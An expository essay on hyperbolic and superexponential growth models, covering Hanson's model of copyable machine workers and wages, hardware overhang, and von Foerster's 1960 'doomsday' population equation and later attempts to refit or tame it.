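Bettencourt and colleagues argued that resources would run short before any city reached the infinity, and that growth would then reverse and end in collapse. The decline could be severe because, in the equation, when p is above 1, a shrinking city's resources fall faster than its maintenance needs, so the shortfall grows as a proportion of its size.

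To escape, the city has to innovate in a way that loosens the limit on its resources and starts a new cycle of growth. But the time before the next crisis falls roughly as 1/X^(p−1), where X is the city's size at the start of the cycle. With p = 1.15, a city that has doubled in size has about 10 per cent less time than before. If every cycle doubles the city's size and the first lasts 40 years, the tenth lasts 16 years and the thirtieth only two. Even an endless series of cycles would last only about 400 years in total. Innovation therefore only postpones the infinity, since infinitely many major innovations would have to arrive within that time. The city would run into other limits long before then, because by the start of the thirtieth cycle it would be more than 500 million times its original size.

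## Economies of copyable minds

An economy can build more machines within months, but adding human workers takes much longer. According to *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), a person takes nine months to gestate and then two or even three decades to start productive work, depending on the job. Raising a child in the United States cost between 216,000 and 252,000 dollars over 18 years. A mind that runs on a computer can be duplicated as fast as its files can be copied, at no cost beyond the hardware that runs it. Once one such mind has learned a skilled job, any number of copies can start doing it the same day.

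Sandberg ended the survey by concluding that either small increasing returns or cheap copying of minds can produce radical growth. In 2010, Kaas, Rayhawk, Salamon and Salamon wrote a paper on the economic effects of software minds. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, argued that AI design might advance rapidly after the first human-level AI, partly because software can be copied and runs faster on faster hardware.

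### Hanson's machine workers

The economist Robin Hanson had already put copying into a standard growth model. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from an equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. Ordinary computers complement workers, so more of them make each worker more productive. The new element is that labour comes in two kinds, which can replace each other perfectly:

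L = H + U

H stands for human workers, and U stands for machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. Both kinds of computer have the same price, which falls steadily.

At first nobody builds intelligent machines, because they cost too much. A machine has to earn enough to cover the interest on its purchase price and the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. If it costs 100,000 dollars, interest is 5 per cent and prices halve every two years, it has to earn about 40,000 dollars in its first year. As long as people will do the job for less, U stays at zero, computers only complement labour, and wages rise with output per person. Once machines become cheaper than people, investors keep building them until the wage has fallen to what a machine costs. After that, wages fall with the price of computers.

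The growth rate of output is

(g + an + cd)/(1 − β − c)

where g is the growth rate of general technology, n is that of the human population, and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The exponent on human labour is a, and the exponent on everything made of computers is c. Before the switch, a = α and c = γ. Afterwards a is zero and c is α + γ, because machines have taken over labour's role. This raises growth in two ways. The top of the fraction now contains the rapid fall in computer prices in place of slow population growth, and the bottom gets smaller because the economy can produce more of its own inputs.

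Hanson used α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, and assumed that general technology grows 1 per cent a year, population grows 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. The table shows the result and how it changes with different assumptions. The last two rows apply the formula to cases he did not work out.

| Assumption | Growth before the switch | Growth after | Doubling time after |
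|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's main values | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| People keep a fifth of labour's former share | 4.3% | 31% | 27 months |
| All three exponents 20 per cent higher, general technology slower | 4.3% | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Computer prices halve every 8 months | 7.2% | 126% | under 7 months |
| Computer prices stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

The tenfold jump therefore depends heavily on computers continuing to get cheaper. With constant prices, replacing all human labour raises growth by only about half. Prices that halve every eight months are not an extravagant assumption, however. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite estimates that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year. If hardware prices also halve every two years, the cost of a given amount of machine work halves every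 eight months. (Trammell and Korinek wrote their review, which they revised in 2025, partly because most of the models in Sandberg's survey do not explain how AI would fit into standard economics.)

Growth is also very sensitive to the exponents, because they appear in the denominator. Hanson's add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. If they added up to 1, as in many growth models, the denominator would be zero after the switch, and steady growth would be impossible as long as computers kept getting cheaper. Hanson assumed diminishing returns "to avoid super-exponential growth", which makes the estimates conservative but also prevents the model from producing an explosion.

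Little has to happen before the switch. With Hanson's values, wages rise by 2.8 per cent a year and machine prices fall by 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. A machine that costs a thousand times too much becomes competitive after about 18 years, and one that costs ten times too much after six. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages alone would eventually be enough. If machines never got cheaper, the thousandfold gap would take about 250 years to close.

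To account for machines taking over some jobs long before others, Hanson built a second version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how large an advantage people have over computers. In one example, this advantage is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way up the range as in one a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, machines could then go from doing 25 per cent of job types to 75 per cent in four years. The growth figure assumes that the acceleration has already begun, but at the old 2.8 per cent a year, the same change would still take only about six years.

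### Wages and ownership

After the switch in Hanson's main case, output grows about 90-fold in ten years, while wages fall to 1/32 of their former level. This ruins people who live only on wages, but people who own a constant fraction of the economy's capital, which now includes the machine workers, become 90 times as rich. Someone who initially gets 95 per cent of their income from wages and 5 per cent from capital ends up with four and a half times their original income, nearly all of it from capital. Average human income can therefore rise greatly while wages collapse, but only if people own the machines or have lent the money to build them.

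The fall in wages is less certain than the growth. Hanson noted that customers might want some services only from real people. In the table's second row, people therefore keep a fifth of labour's former share, and their wages rise with the economy, by almost 30 per cent a year.

Trammell and Korinek compare human-like robots to immigrants. If the robots have exactly the same skills as the existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, the existing workers' total wages rise, though some occupations earn less. Wages can still fall if better robots draw investment away from the tools that people use, or if people and robots have to share a fixed amount of land. Hanson's model combines perfect substitutes with diminishing returns to all inputs together, so it is among the less favourable cases for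 workers.

### Machines that build machines

A small example shows why full substitution matters so much. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit of output a year. A machine costs two units, never wears out and does one worker's job. The economy invests a fifth of its output in machines. In the first year it spends 20 units on 10 machines, so output rises to 110. The next year it spends 22 units on 11 machines, and output rises to 121. Growth stays at 10 per cent a year forever, because the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. After fifty years output is over a hundred times its original level. Each worker still earns one unit, but workers' share of income has fallen below 1 per cent.

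If the machines instead needed people to operate them, each new machine would add less than the last. Suppose growth starts at the same 10 per cent, but capital's share of income is a third and the number of workers is fixed. After fifty years, output is a little over three times as high and growth has fallen below 1 per cent a year. If machines can fully replace workers, returns no longer diminish, but output still grows exponentially and never reaches infinity.

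Output can blow up only if technology responds to the size of the economy. The table shows how output, starting at two units and compounding continuously, grows under three rules for the price of a machine.

| Price of a machine | Output in year 25 | Year 50 | Year 99 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at two units | 12 times | 148 times | 20,000 times | Never |
| Falls by 7 per cent whenever output doubles | 18 times | 1,024 times | 10^20 times | Year 100 |
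| Falls by 7 per cent every year | 890 times | 10^20 times | about 10^634 times | Never |

Under the middle rule, growth makes machine prices fall faster and cheaper machines speed up growth, so the feedback exponent is 1.1. Under the last rule, prices fall on a fixed schedule, so growth is double exponential and there is no singularity. The economy under the last rule is still far ahead in year 99, and people living through the first half-century would have much more reason to worry about it than about the economy under the middle rule.

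Hanson also tried a version with this kind of response, in which technology improves and computers get cheaper as the economy gains experience in making things. He set the strength of the learning so that output again doubled every 16 years before the switch. When machines take over just 4 per cent of human labour's share, lowering its exponent from 0.25 to 0.24, growth can no longer be steady and keeps accelerating. Since all the relationships are powers, output reaches infinity in finite time if people keep investing a fixed share of it. In the version without learning, a loss of about this size only shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 14. Sandberg wrote that adding endogenous growth does not change Hanson's essential conclusions. That is true of the direction of the effect, but without endogenous growth output rises exponentially and does not reach infinity in finite time.

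Resources that nobody can produce, such as land, would slow growth. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land receives 5 per cent of income and machines can do all the work. Growth then settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times if capital receives a third of income. Land prevents superexponential growth in this case, but if technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the economy still grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles about every three and a half years.

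### The supply of capital

In the example above, a machine earns back half its cost every year, yet people invest only a fifth of their output. With such returns they would probably invest more. Hanson examined this in another 1998 paper, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, which Sandberg summarises. Its model has two modes of growth, depending on what limits investment.

In the slow mode, people's impatience limits investment. They fund any project that pays enough to make waiting worthwhile, so competition keeps returns close to that level. In the fast mode, opportunities are so good that people invest nearly everything they have, so their total wealth limits investment. In a textbook model of saving, people whose impatience is 3 per cent a year let their wealth grow at the rate of return minus 3 per cent. If capital earns 5 per cent, they reinvest 40 per cent of that income and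 their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. If it earns 50 per cent, they reinvest 94 per cent and their wealth grows by 47 per cent a year.

As technology improves, the demand for capital slowly rises and pushes the economy towards the fast mode. Hanson extended the past rise in savings rates to put the change somewhere "near the year 2150". There is little reason to rely on this date, because Sandberg reports that the fast mode requires fine-tuning both the savings rate and the fraction of investment that comes back as returns, and a trend in saving does not explain why investments would become so profitable. Copyable workers would explain this, but they could arrive at any time, regardless of the savings rate.

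People might also respond to sudden wealth by saving less. Trammell and Korinek show that this would not usually prevent an acceleration. If machines replace labour completely and their productivity rises at a steady rate, consumption grows double exponentially under standard assumptions about saving. Lower saving would prevent this only if people became less and less willing to postpone consumption, without limit, as they got richer.

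### Brain emulations and Malthus

Hanson's workers could be AI systems, but he thought brain emulations, or "uploads", more promising. To make one, engineers would scan a particular human brain and run a model of its cells on a computer. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compared this to moving a program to a new computer without understanding how the program works. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, he guessed that emulation offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. AI has since advanced much faster by training on data than by copying brains, but the economic argument applies to any such mind that can be copied.

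The 1994 paper explains how copying lowers wages with the example of a contract lawyer who becomes an upload. Suppose someone offers to lend her the price of a new computer brain so that a copy of her can start work. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life she considers worth living. Copies of her can accept the same offer until the wages of contract lawyers fall to the lowest level she would accept. Most other lawyers may refuse to be copied, but one willing lawyer can fill the whole market. In Hanson's formula, quoted by Gizmodo, the resulting wage is the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. If training costs ten million dollars and there are a million copies, it adds ten dollars to what each copy has to earn.

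This is a Malthusian economy, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Kremer's model of human history works the same way until population can no longer keep up with technology. People escaped subsistence wages because they take so long to raise, but copies can be made quickly enough for their population to keep up with any rate of growth. In Hanson's machine-intelligence model, output grows by 45 per cent a year but the number of machine workers grows by 80 per cent, so output per mind falls by about 35 per cent a year. Wages stop falling when they barely cover a machine's hardware, energy and space, which may be far less than a person needs to live.

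An Econlib discussion of Hanson's later work calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans over several centuries, but accepts that it would apply to minds that people can copy like software. Hanson's own papers give some reasons the process might be slower. New workers take time to learn each job from their colleagues, early uploads without good bodies could do only some kinds of work, and a million copies of one person may lack the variety of ideas that creative work needs. Laws could also limit copying, though Hanson expected modest enforcement to restrict it only modestly.

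Hanson's forecast assumes that there are machines that do most mental work as well as humans, in large numbers and at falling cost. The machines need not be more intelligent than people, so the forecast avoids the difficulties of measuring intelligence that arise in models of an intelligence explosion. It does not predict when anyone will build such machines.

### If software is the bottleneck

How suddenly copies of a human-level AI could arrive depends on how much computing power is available when the first one appears. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) examines a common argument that human-level AI would follow cheap hardware within about two decades, and so arrive before 2060. Sandberg summarised their talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

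They found that better hardware improves AI, but often by less than better software does. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. This might be because progress needs rare insights and experiments that must be done in sequence. If so, ten thousand researchers working for a year probably can't match a thousand working for ten years.

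If the software is easy to develop, human-level AI arrives as soon as the most expensive computers can run it. Little hardware is left over for copies, so the number of machine workers at first grows only as fast as computing power. If the software is hard to develop, hardware keeps improving in the meantime. If the breakthrough comes 30 years after the first computer able to run a human-level mind, and the price of computing has halved every 18 months, the money that would have bought one such computer now buys about a million. Shulman and Sandberg called this a "hardware overhang" and concluded that it is hard to argue consistently for a singularity that comes late but develops smoothly. Sandberg considered the late version more dangerous because people would have little warning and little time to make the machines safe.

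The argument assumes that developing an AI system takes no more computing power than running it, but training a large model now takes vastly more computation than running one copy. The computers that trained it can then run many copies at once, so an early breakthrough could also come with a substantial overhang.

Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, and the brain performs about 10^15 computations a second, the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. This is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the capacity had been doubling every ten months. The result depends heavily on the figure used for the brain. Sotala cites a range of 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second for emulating a brain in real time. The same chips could run about 10,000 emulations at the low end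 of that range and less than one at the high end.

### Machine workers and growth in 2026

By late 2026, AI companies were running hundreds of copies of a model in parallel on a single task. The effect on the whole economy was hard to see. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.2 per cent in the year to the second quarter.

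Growth this slow counts against one of Hanson's forecasts. In 1998 he mentioned that a projection from past growth modes gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years, though with large uncertainty. Slow growth is consistent with the machine-intelligence model, which predicts ordinary growth until machines can replace most workers at a lower cost. Before then, even many copies can have a modest effect. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much parallel processors can speed up a program. If a thousand copies share a fifth of the work and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job is done only 25 per cent faster. Spread over ten years, that adds 2.3 per cent a year to output per hour.

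Growth also rises slowly until automation is nearly complete. In a simple model that Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α), where g is the rate of technological progress and α is capital's share of income. If g is 1 per cent, growth is 1.5 per cent when capital receives a third of income, 2 per cent when it receives half, and 10 per cent when it receives nine tenths. They also note a problem for the model, because automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, yet growth and capital's share stayed roughly constant for much of that time.

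Replacing people with machines would lower labour's share of output, which was 53.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest in the series (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). In the simple model, though, a fall from 60 to 53.8 per cent raises growth only from 1.7 to 1.9 per cent a year, a change too small to detect in the data. The share can also fall for other reasons. The Bureau reported in September that profits per unit of output had risen by 17.8 per cent in a year, which might reflect higher prices as easily as cheaper machine labour.

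Ordinary growth is compatible with Hanson's model but doesn't support it either, since models in which machines never replace most workers also predict it. A test would need machines that do nearly all jobs, including physical ones, for less than a person's wage. If output still grew by only 2 or 3 per cent a year after investors had had several years to build them, the models of full substitution would be wrong about growth. Income figures could then help explain why. A technical note from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving lists land, energy and materials among the possible limits on a takeoff in growth. If these were holding growth back, their owners should receive a rapidly growing share of income. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income and that this share has not risen appreciably.

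## Curves fitted to world population

Kremer derived an infinite population from a theory about inventors. Thirty-three years earlier, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) had arrived at almost the same equation in *Doomsday*, an article in *Science*, by fitting a curve to population estimates. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

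### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so fewer of their offspring survive as numbers rise, and the population levels off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster's team thought people might be different because they can communicate. In game theory terms, animals that can't communicate each play against all the others, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may be better at handling hazards and improving living conditions, so the growth rate may rise with the population N instead of falling.

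The team assumed that the growth rate rises as a power of N, which gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

and they called t₀ "doomsday".

To test this, they searched the literature for estimates of world population, discarded those that seemed to copy one another, and kept 24, dating from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In late 1926, with 100 years left, the formula gives 1.9 billion, and the actual population reached 2 billion in 1927. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent. Its feedback exponent is 1 + 1/0.99, or 2.01, whereas Kremer's theory gives exactly 2.

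The fit put t₀ at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, so doomsday could fall anywhere from 2021 to 2032. That value lies in the middle of November, and the exact day was a joke based on von Foerster's birthday, 13 November, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

However, the team sounded confident about the decade. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his day to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation.

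That percentage is misleading because it measures the gap in calendar years. Measured in population doublings, nearly all of the curve lay outside the data. According to the formula, the population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and would double infinitely many times in the next 67 years.

The early data were also less reliable than the 7 per cent suggests. The formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ, whereas Johansen and Sornette put the figure at about 300 million. The curve fitted the estimates available in 1960 so well that they must have been much lower than later ones. Von Foerster's team also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

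### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1999 | 6.6 billion | 6.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

For three decades, the population was slightly larger than the formula predicted. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) puts the start of the shortfall at around 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the prediction in 1994. With the published constants, the actual and predicted populations are equal at about the turn of that year.

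The formula's growth rate had diverged from the actual rate long before. World population reached 3 billion in 1960, 4 billion in 1974, 5 billion in 1987 and 6 billion in 1999. Average annual growth therefore fell from 2.1 to 1.7 to 1.5 per cent over the three intervals, while under the formula it would have risen from 1.7 to 2.1 to 3.0 per cent. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, dates the peak in the growth rate to the 1960s, the decade in which the original paper came out.

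The formula's figure for total population was still impressively accurate in 1990, although the acceleration it described had stopped twenty years earlier. This was because the actual population was already about 7 per cent above the formula's figure in 1960, and fast growth over the next few years widened the gap. The gap then took nearly two decades to close.

### What the authors meant

At the start of 2026 the formula gives 205 billion people. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual figure that October at around 8.3 billion and noted that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates. The mathematician Sarah Hart, asked by the BBC for comment on the day before the predicted doomsday, explained in *News just in* (Hart, 2026) that the paper did not share the usual fear of starvation because people,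 unlike bacteria in a dish, can think. Von Foerster's team accepted that technology would keep feeding everyone and concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would instead "be squeezed to death".

It was unclear from the start how seriously they meant this. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026), published three days before the predicted date. He describes von Foerster as a man who had trained as a magician and never broke character. In an early draft of their article, humanity choked to death instead of being squeezed. Von Foerster defended the article in spirited replies to critics, including a withering answer he sent to *Science* before learning that the letter he was answering was a joke. He never wrote about population again after these replies.

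The computer scientist Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, is surer about its intention. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) writes that von Foerster never believed in the 2026 date and expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. According to Rocha, the paper was meant to show how hopeless it is to project a fixed model of a system that regulates itself, and to persuade people to act before finite resources forced them to. Rocha was responding to Javier Birchenall's article *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (*Science*, 2026). He says Birchenall credits the old paper for its modelling and early successes, and describes its eventual failure, but misses the irony.

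The last page of the 1960 paper supports Rocha on the main point. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time, or a little over two children per family, which the team thought would be extraordinarily difficult. Mapping Ignorance reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, so the world has made roughly the proposed cut without such a mechanism.

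In Gibbs, Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for the possibility that people "might choose to have fewer children". This is a little harsh, since the paper discusses smaller families at length, but it treats them as something society would have to impose, and mentions legislation and heavy taxes. In a November 1960 letter that MacEachern found in the archive, a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, told von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted. Her view was closer to what happened than the paper's. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly, but his equation could not represent her point because its growth rate depended only on the number of people.

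### Explaining the acceleration

Several later models replaced the bare formula with a mechanism. The simplest is a pair of equations by the Russian anthropologist Andrey Korotayev, which Sandberg reproduces:

N′ = a(bT − N)N

T′ = cNT

The first is a logistic equation for the population N, whose ceiling, bT, rises with the level of technology T. The second is Kremer's equation for ideas.

Kremer assumed that the population is always at the ceiling. In Korotayev's version it lags behind, but the result is the same. If the population is a constant fraction of the ceiling, both must grow at the same relative rate, cN. Setting the two growth rates equal gives the fraction as a/(a + c), so if a is four times c, the population settles at 80 per cent of what technology could support. From then on N′ = cN², so the population again follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite time.

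The two equations therefore explain the curve up to about 1970 but not why it ended. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), from the same line of work, covers the years 1 to 1973, a period that ends when the acceleration did.

Heylighen, the cyberneticist whose advice about models Sandberg followed, thought the equations could still hold despite the slowdown. Biologists distinguish species that produce many short-lived offspring from species that produce few and invest heavily in each. Heylighen suggested that humanity had moved from the first strategy towards the second. Parents have fewer children but educate them for longer, and each child later contributes more. In the equation for technology, N then matters less and T matters more. Sandberg reports that Heylighen expected the larger trend to continue and produce a global "superorganism"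 fairly soon.

This is a reasonable description of what families did, but it doesn't restore the acceleration. If better education doubles what each person contributes, c doubles, and with a constant population technology still grows exponentially, at twice the previous rate. For the growth rate to keep rising, every generation would have to contribute more than the last, indefinitely, but people can spend only so many years at school. Even the one-off increase is hard to find. Schooling expanded enormously after the Second World War, while productivity growth, as Jones pointed out against Kremer's equation, stayed constant or fell.

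The political scientist Rein Taagepera published a more elaborate model in 1979, with population P, technology T and a stock of nonrenewable resources R. Technology grows according to

T′ = h[P/(U + P)]^m T

where h, m and U are constants. While the population is far below U, more people mean faster progress. Far above U, extra people make almost no difference, and technology grows at the constant rate h. Technology also does two things for the population. It speeds up growth, though never beyond a maximum rate k₀, and it raises the number of people the Earth can support. That number falls as resources run out.

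To begin with, when population and technology are low and resources plentiful, population and technology speed each other up, and the population grows hyperbolically with a feedback exponent of about 1 + m. What follows depends on which of these conditions fails first:

- If resources run short, the population levels off and probably declines.
- If people start recycling most materials, or their use of resources per head stabilises, hyperbolic growth continues until something else stops it.
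- If the population becomes large while resources remain, technology grows exponentially and the population double exponentially.

The last of these can't go on indefinitely, and the model never produces an infinity, because the population's growth rate can't exceed k₀. Taagepera pointed out that the model still has crises, in which growth switches from one mode to another, possibly very quickly.

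None of the three outcomes quite matches the half-century that followed. Growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children as they became richer, but in Taagepera's equations better technology can only raise the population growth rate. Kremer's later model included the effect of income on births, but growth had already been slowing for two decades by then.

### Removing the infinity by hand

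In the 1990s the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza took a more direct approach. A hyperbola adds C/(T − t)² people a year, where T is now the date of the infinity and C is a constant. This number explodes because the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero. Kapitza added a constant to the bottom:

dN/dt = C/((T − t)² + τ²)

The new constant τ is a human time scale, which Golosovsky (2009), in *Models of the World human population growth*, gives as about 45 years, the lifespan of a generation. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* uses a τ of 42 years, a C of 186 billion and a T of 2007. Centuries before T, the extra term hardly matters and the curve is close to von Foerster's, but near T the term dominates. The yearly gain peaks in 2007 at C/τ², or about 105 million people, then declines symmetrically, and the population levels off at πC/τ, or 14 billion.

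With these constants, the equation gives 4.1, 6.1 and 8.3 billion for the three years in the earlier table, and 8.8 billion for 2026. These figures are much more accurate than von Foerster's, although Kapitza had already seen the slowdown when he chose the constants.

The idea resembles Ord's minimum generation time. However strong the feedback, people need decades to grow up and have children, so a population can't respond to its own growth in a month. But Kapitza's equation doesn't derive the slowdown from anything people do. The date is the only variable on its right-hand side, so the yearly gain would be the same in 2007 whether the world then had one billion people or ten. *Will the Population of Humanity in the Future be Stabilized?* objects that the theory has no parameters for internal or external control. The ceiling of 14 billion follows only from the constants, and a τ of 45 years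 would lower it to 13 billion.

The physicist Victor Yakovenko recently made a similar repair. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023, and found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000. It would reach infinity in 2030. To fit the years since 2000, Yakovenko borrowed a formula from quantum physics for two lines that approach each other but never cross:

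N = 263 billion/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, the curve is almost the same as the plain hyperbola. In 2030, the first term under the root vanishes, so the population reaches a maximum of 8.2 billion and then falls as steeply as it rose.

This fits the data up to 2023 well, but the predicted maximum already looks too low. DeGeurin gives a population of 8.3 billion for October 2026, which is above that maximum four years before the predicted peak. The World Bank series that Yakovenko used runs slightly lower than the United Nations figures, which may account for part of the gap. The larger problem is that only the choice of formula makes the peak fall in the year when the old hyperbola would have gone to infinity and makes the decline mirror the rise.

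Kostya Trachenko and Alessio Zaccone also revisited the 1960 scenario with their own model. Gizmodo reported that the population could crash by 2064, but Zaccone stressed that this illustrated how sensitive such equations are to sudden changes and was "not a forecast".

### Johansen and Sornette's oscillations

Johansen and Sornette accepted the infinity and tried to date it more precisely. They used population figures for the years 0 to 1998, estimates of world output for the same period, and stock-market indices, the longest of which was the Dow Jones index extended back to 1790. All of these had grown faster than exponentially.

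Their explanation starts, like Korotayev's, from a logistic equation with a rising ceiling. If the ceiling grows faster than the population, the population never feels it, and growth follows a power law that goes to infinity at a critical date t_c. They fitted

p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^z

where A and B are constants and z is negative. For population, the best fit put the infinity in 2078, with z about −1.9. The Dow Jones index gave 2068 and the S&P index 2067.

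They did not trust these dates because many combinations of constants fitted almost equally well. A later date and a steeper exponent have nearly opposite effects on the part of the curve that the data cover. Yakovenko reports that when they fixed the critical date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the size of the exponent was 0.88, 1.01 or 1.14 respectively. Each version captured the recent acceleration.

For output and stock prices, they fitted the power law to the logarithm of the data, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. With the critical date fixed, z was close to −1 for all six stock indices, so prices themselves would grow roughly as e^(1/(t_c − t)), far faster than a hyperbola as t approaches t_c. Growth takes this form when the rate of increase of X is proportional to X·(log X)².

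To narrow down the date, they looked at how the data wobble around the curve. Perhaps the wobbles were not just noise. They multiplied part of the power law by

cos(ω ln(t_c − t))

where ω is a constant. This produces waves that get shorter as the critical date approaches. Suppose each wave is half as long as the one before and the critical date is 2050. If one peak comes in 1650, the next come in 1850, 1950, 2000 and 2025, and infinitely many more fit into the last 25 years. Because the spacing of the waves depends on t_c, a few well-placed peaks could in principle fix the date much better than the smooth curve can. Johansen and Sornette called these waves log-periodic oscillations, and pointed out that they also occur in models of fluid flow and of collapsing matter that forms a black hole.

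With the oscillations included, population and the economic series pointed to the same critical date, 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Johansen and Sornette themselves say, population and output are strongly coupled, so the series are not independent. The oscillations also add constants to the formula, which always improves the fit. In the physical examples, the oscillations come from equations that physicists already have good reason to believe, whereas the early oscillations in population would have to show up in centuries for which the totals are partly guesswork.

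They took 2052 as the date of a change of regime, a "critical point" like the temperature at which water boils. They noticed that the population's growth rate had peaked in 1970, about 80 years too soon. They replied that no real transition is perfectly sharp, and that 80 years is only about 4 per cent of the period studied, so the world had probably already entered the transition.

Von Foerster's team had used the same percentage in its forecast, and it works no better as a defence. Eighty years is a small part of two millennia, but it is longer than most people live. If a change of regime may begin 80 years before the critical date, knowing that date to within ten years is little help in predicting when the change will start. The later date doesn't make the population curve accurate either. A plain hyperbola that passes through 6 billion in 1999 and goes to infinity in 2052 gives about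 12 billion people for 2026, almost 50% more than the actual population.

### How far to trust a good fit

Changing the data or the formula greatly changes the date at which the curve goes to infinity. In *Hominid evolution* (2010), a hyperbola that goes to infinity around 2040 fits the population figures up to 2000 well. *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve and suggests trying one that goes to infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, which also fits reasonably well. The table lists the main published fits.

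| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Time of Christ to 1958 | 2026 |
| *Hominid evolution* | Up to 2000 | About 2040 |
| Johansen and Sornette, power law | 0 to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, with oscillations | 0 to 1998 | 2052 ± 10 |
| Yakovenko, earlier curve | 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, later curve | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

In Yakovenko's earlier curve, the population until about 1700 follows an equation with an ordinary exponential term and a small squared term, the same form as Moravec's equation for people and computers working side by side. Had that growth continued, the world would have about 0.8 billion people today, and the population would become infinite in 3130. The much faster hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. So with modern estimates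 of past populations, someone extrapolating from the age of Elizabeth I would have missed 2026 by about a thousand years. Von Foerster's estimate of a 110-year error assumed that Elizabeth already had the right formula.

The error of 5.5 years also assumes that the equation is true and stays true. It measures only how far the date could shift if the scatter in the estimates had been different. The equation later stopped applying, and no amount of extra data from before 1960 would have revealed that it would, because more data would only have narrowed the interval around 2026.

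The long record shows that growth sped up over several centuries as the population rose, and that a constant percentage rate describes those centuries badly. It doesn't show why. Von Foerster's team credited cooperation, Kremer credited inventors, and Yakovenko credits coal and oil, but all three explanations lead to a squared term and very nearly the same curve. They differ on what would end the acceleration, and the curve alone isn't enough to choose between them. Kremer tested his theory further by comparing regions that the sea had separated, where it could have failed in a way that a fit to the world total could not show.

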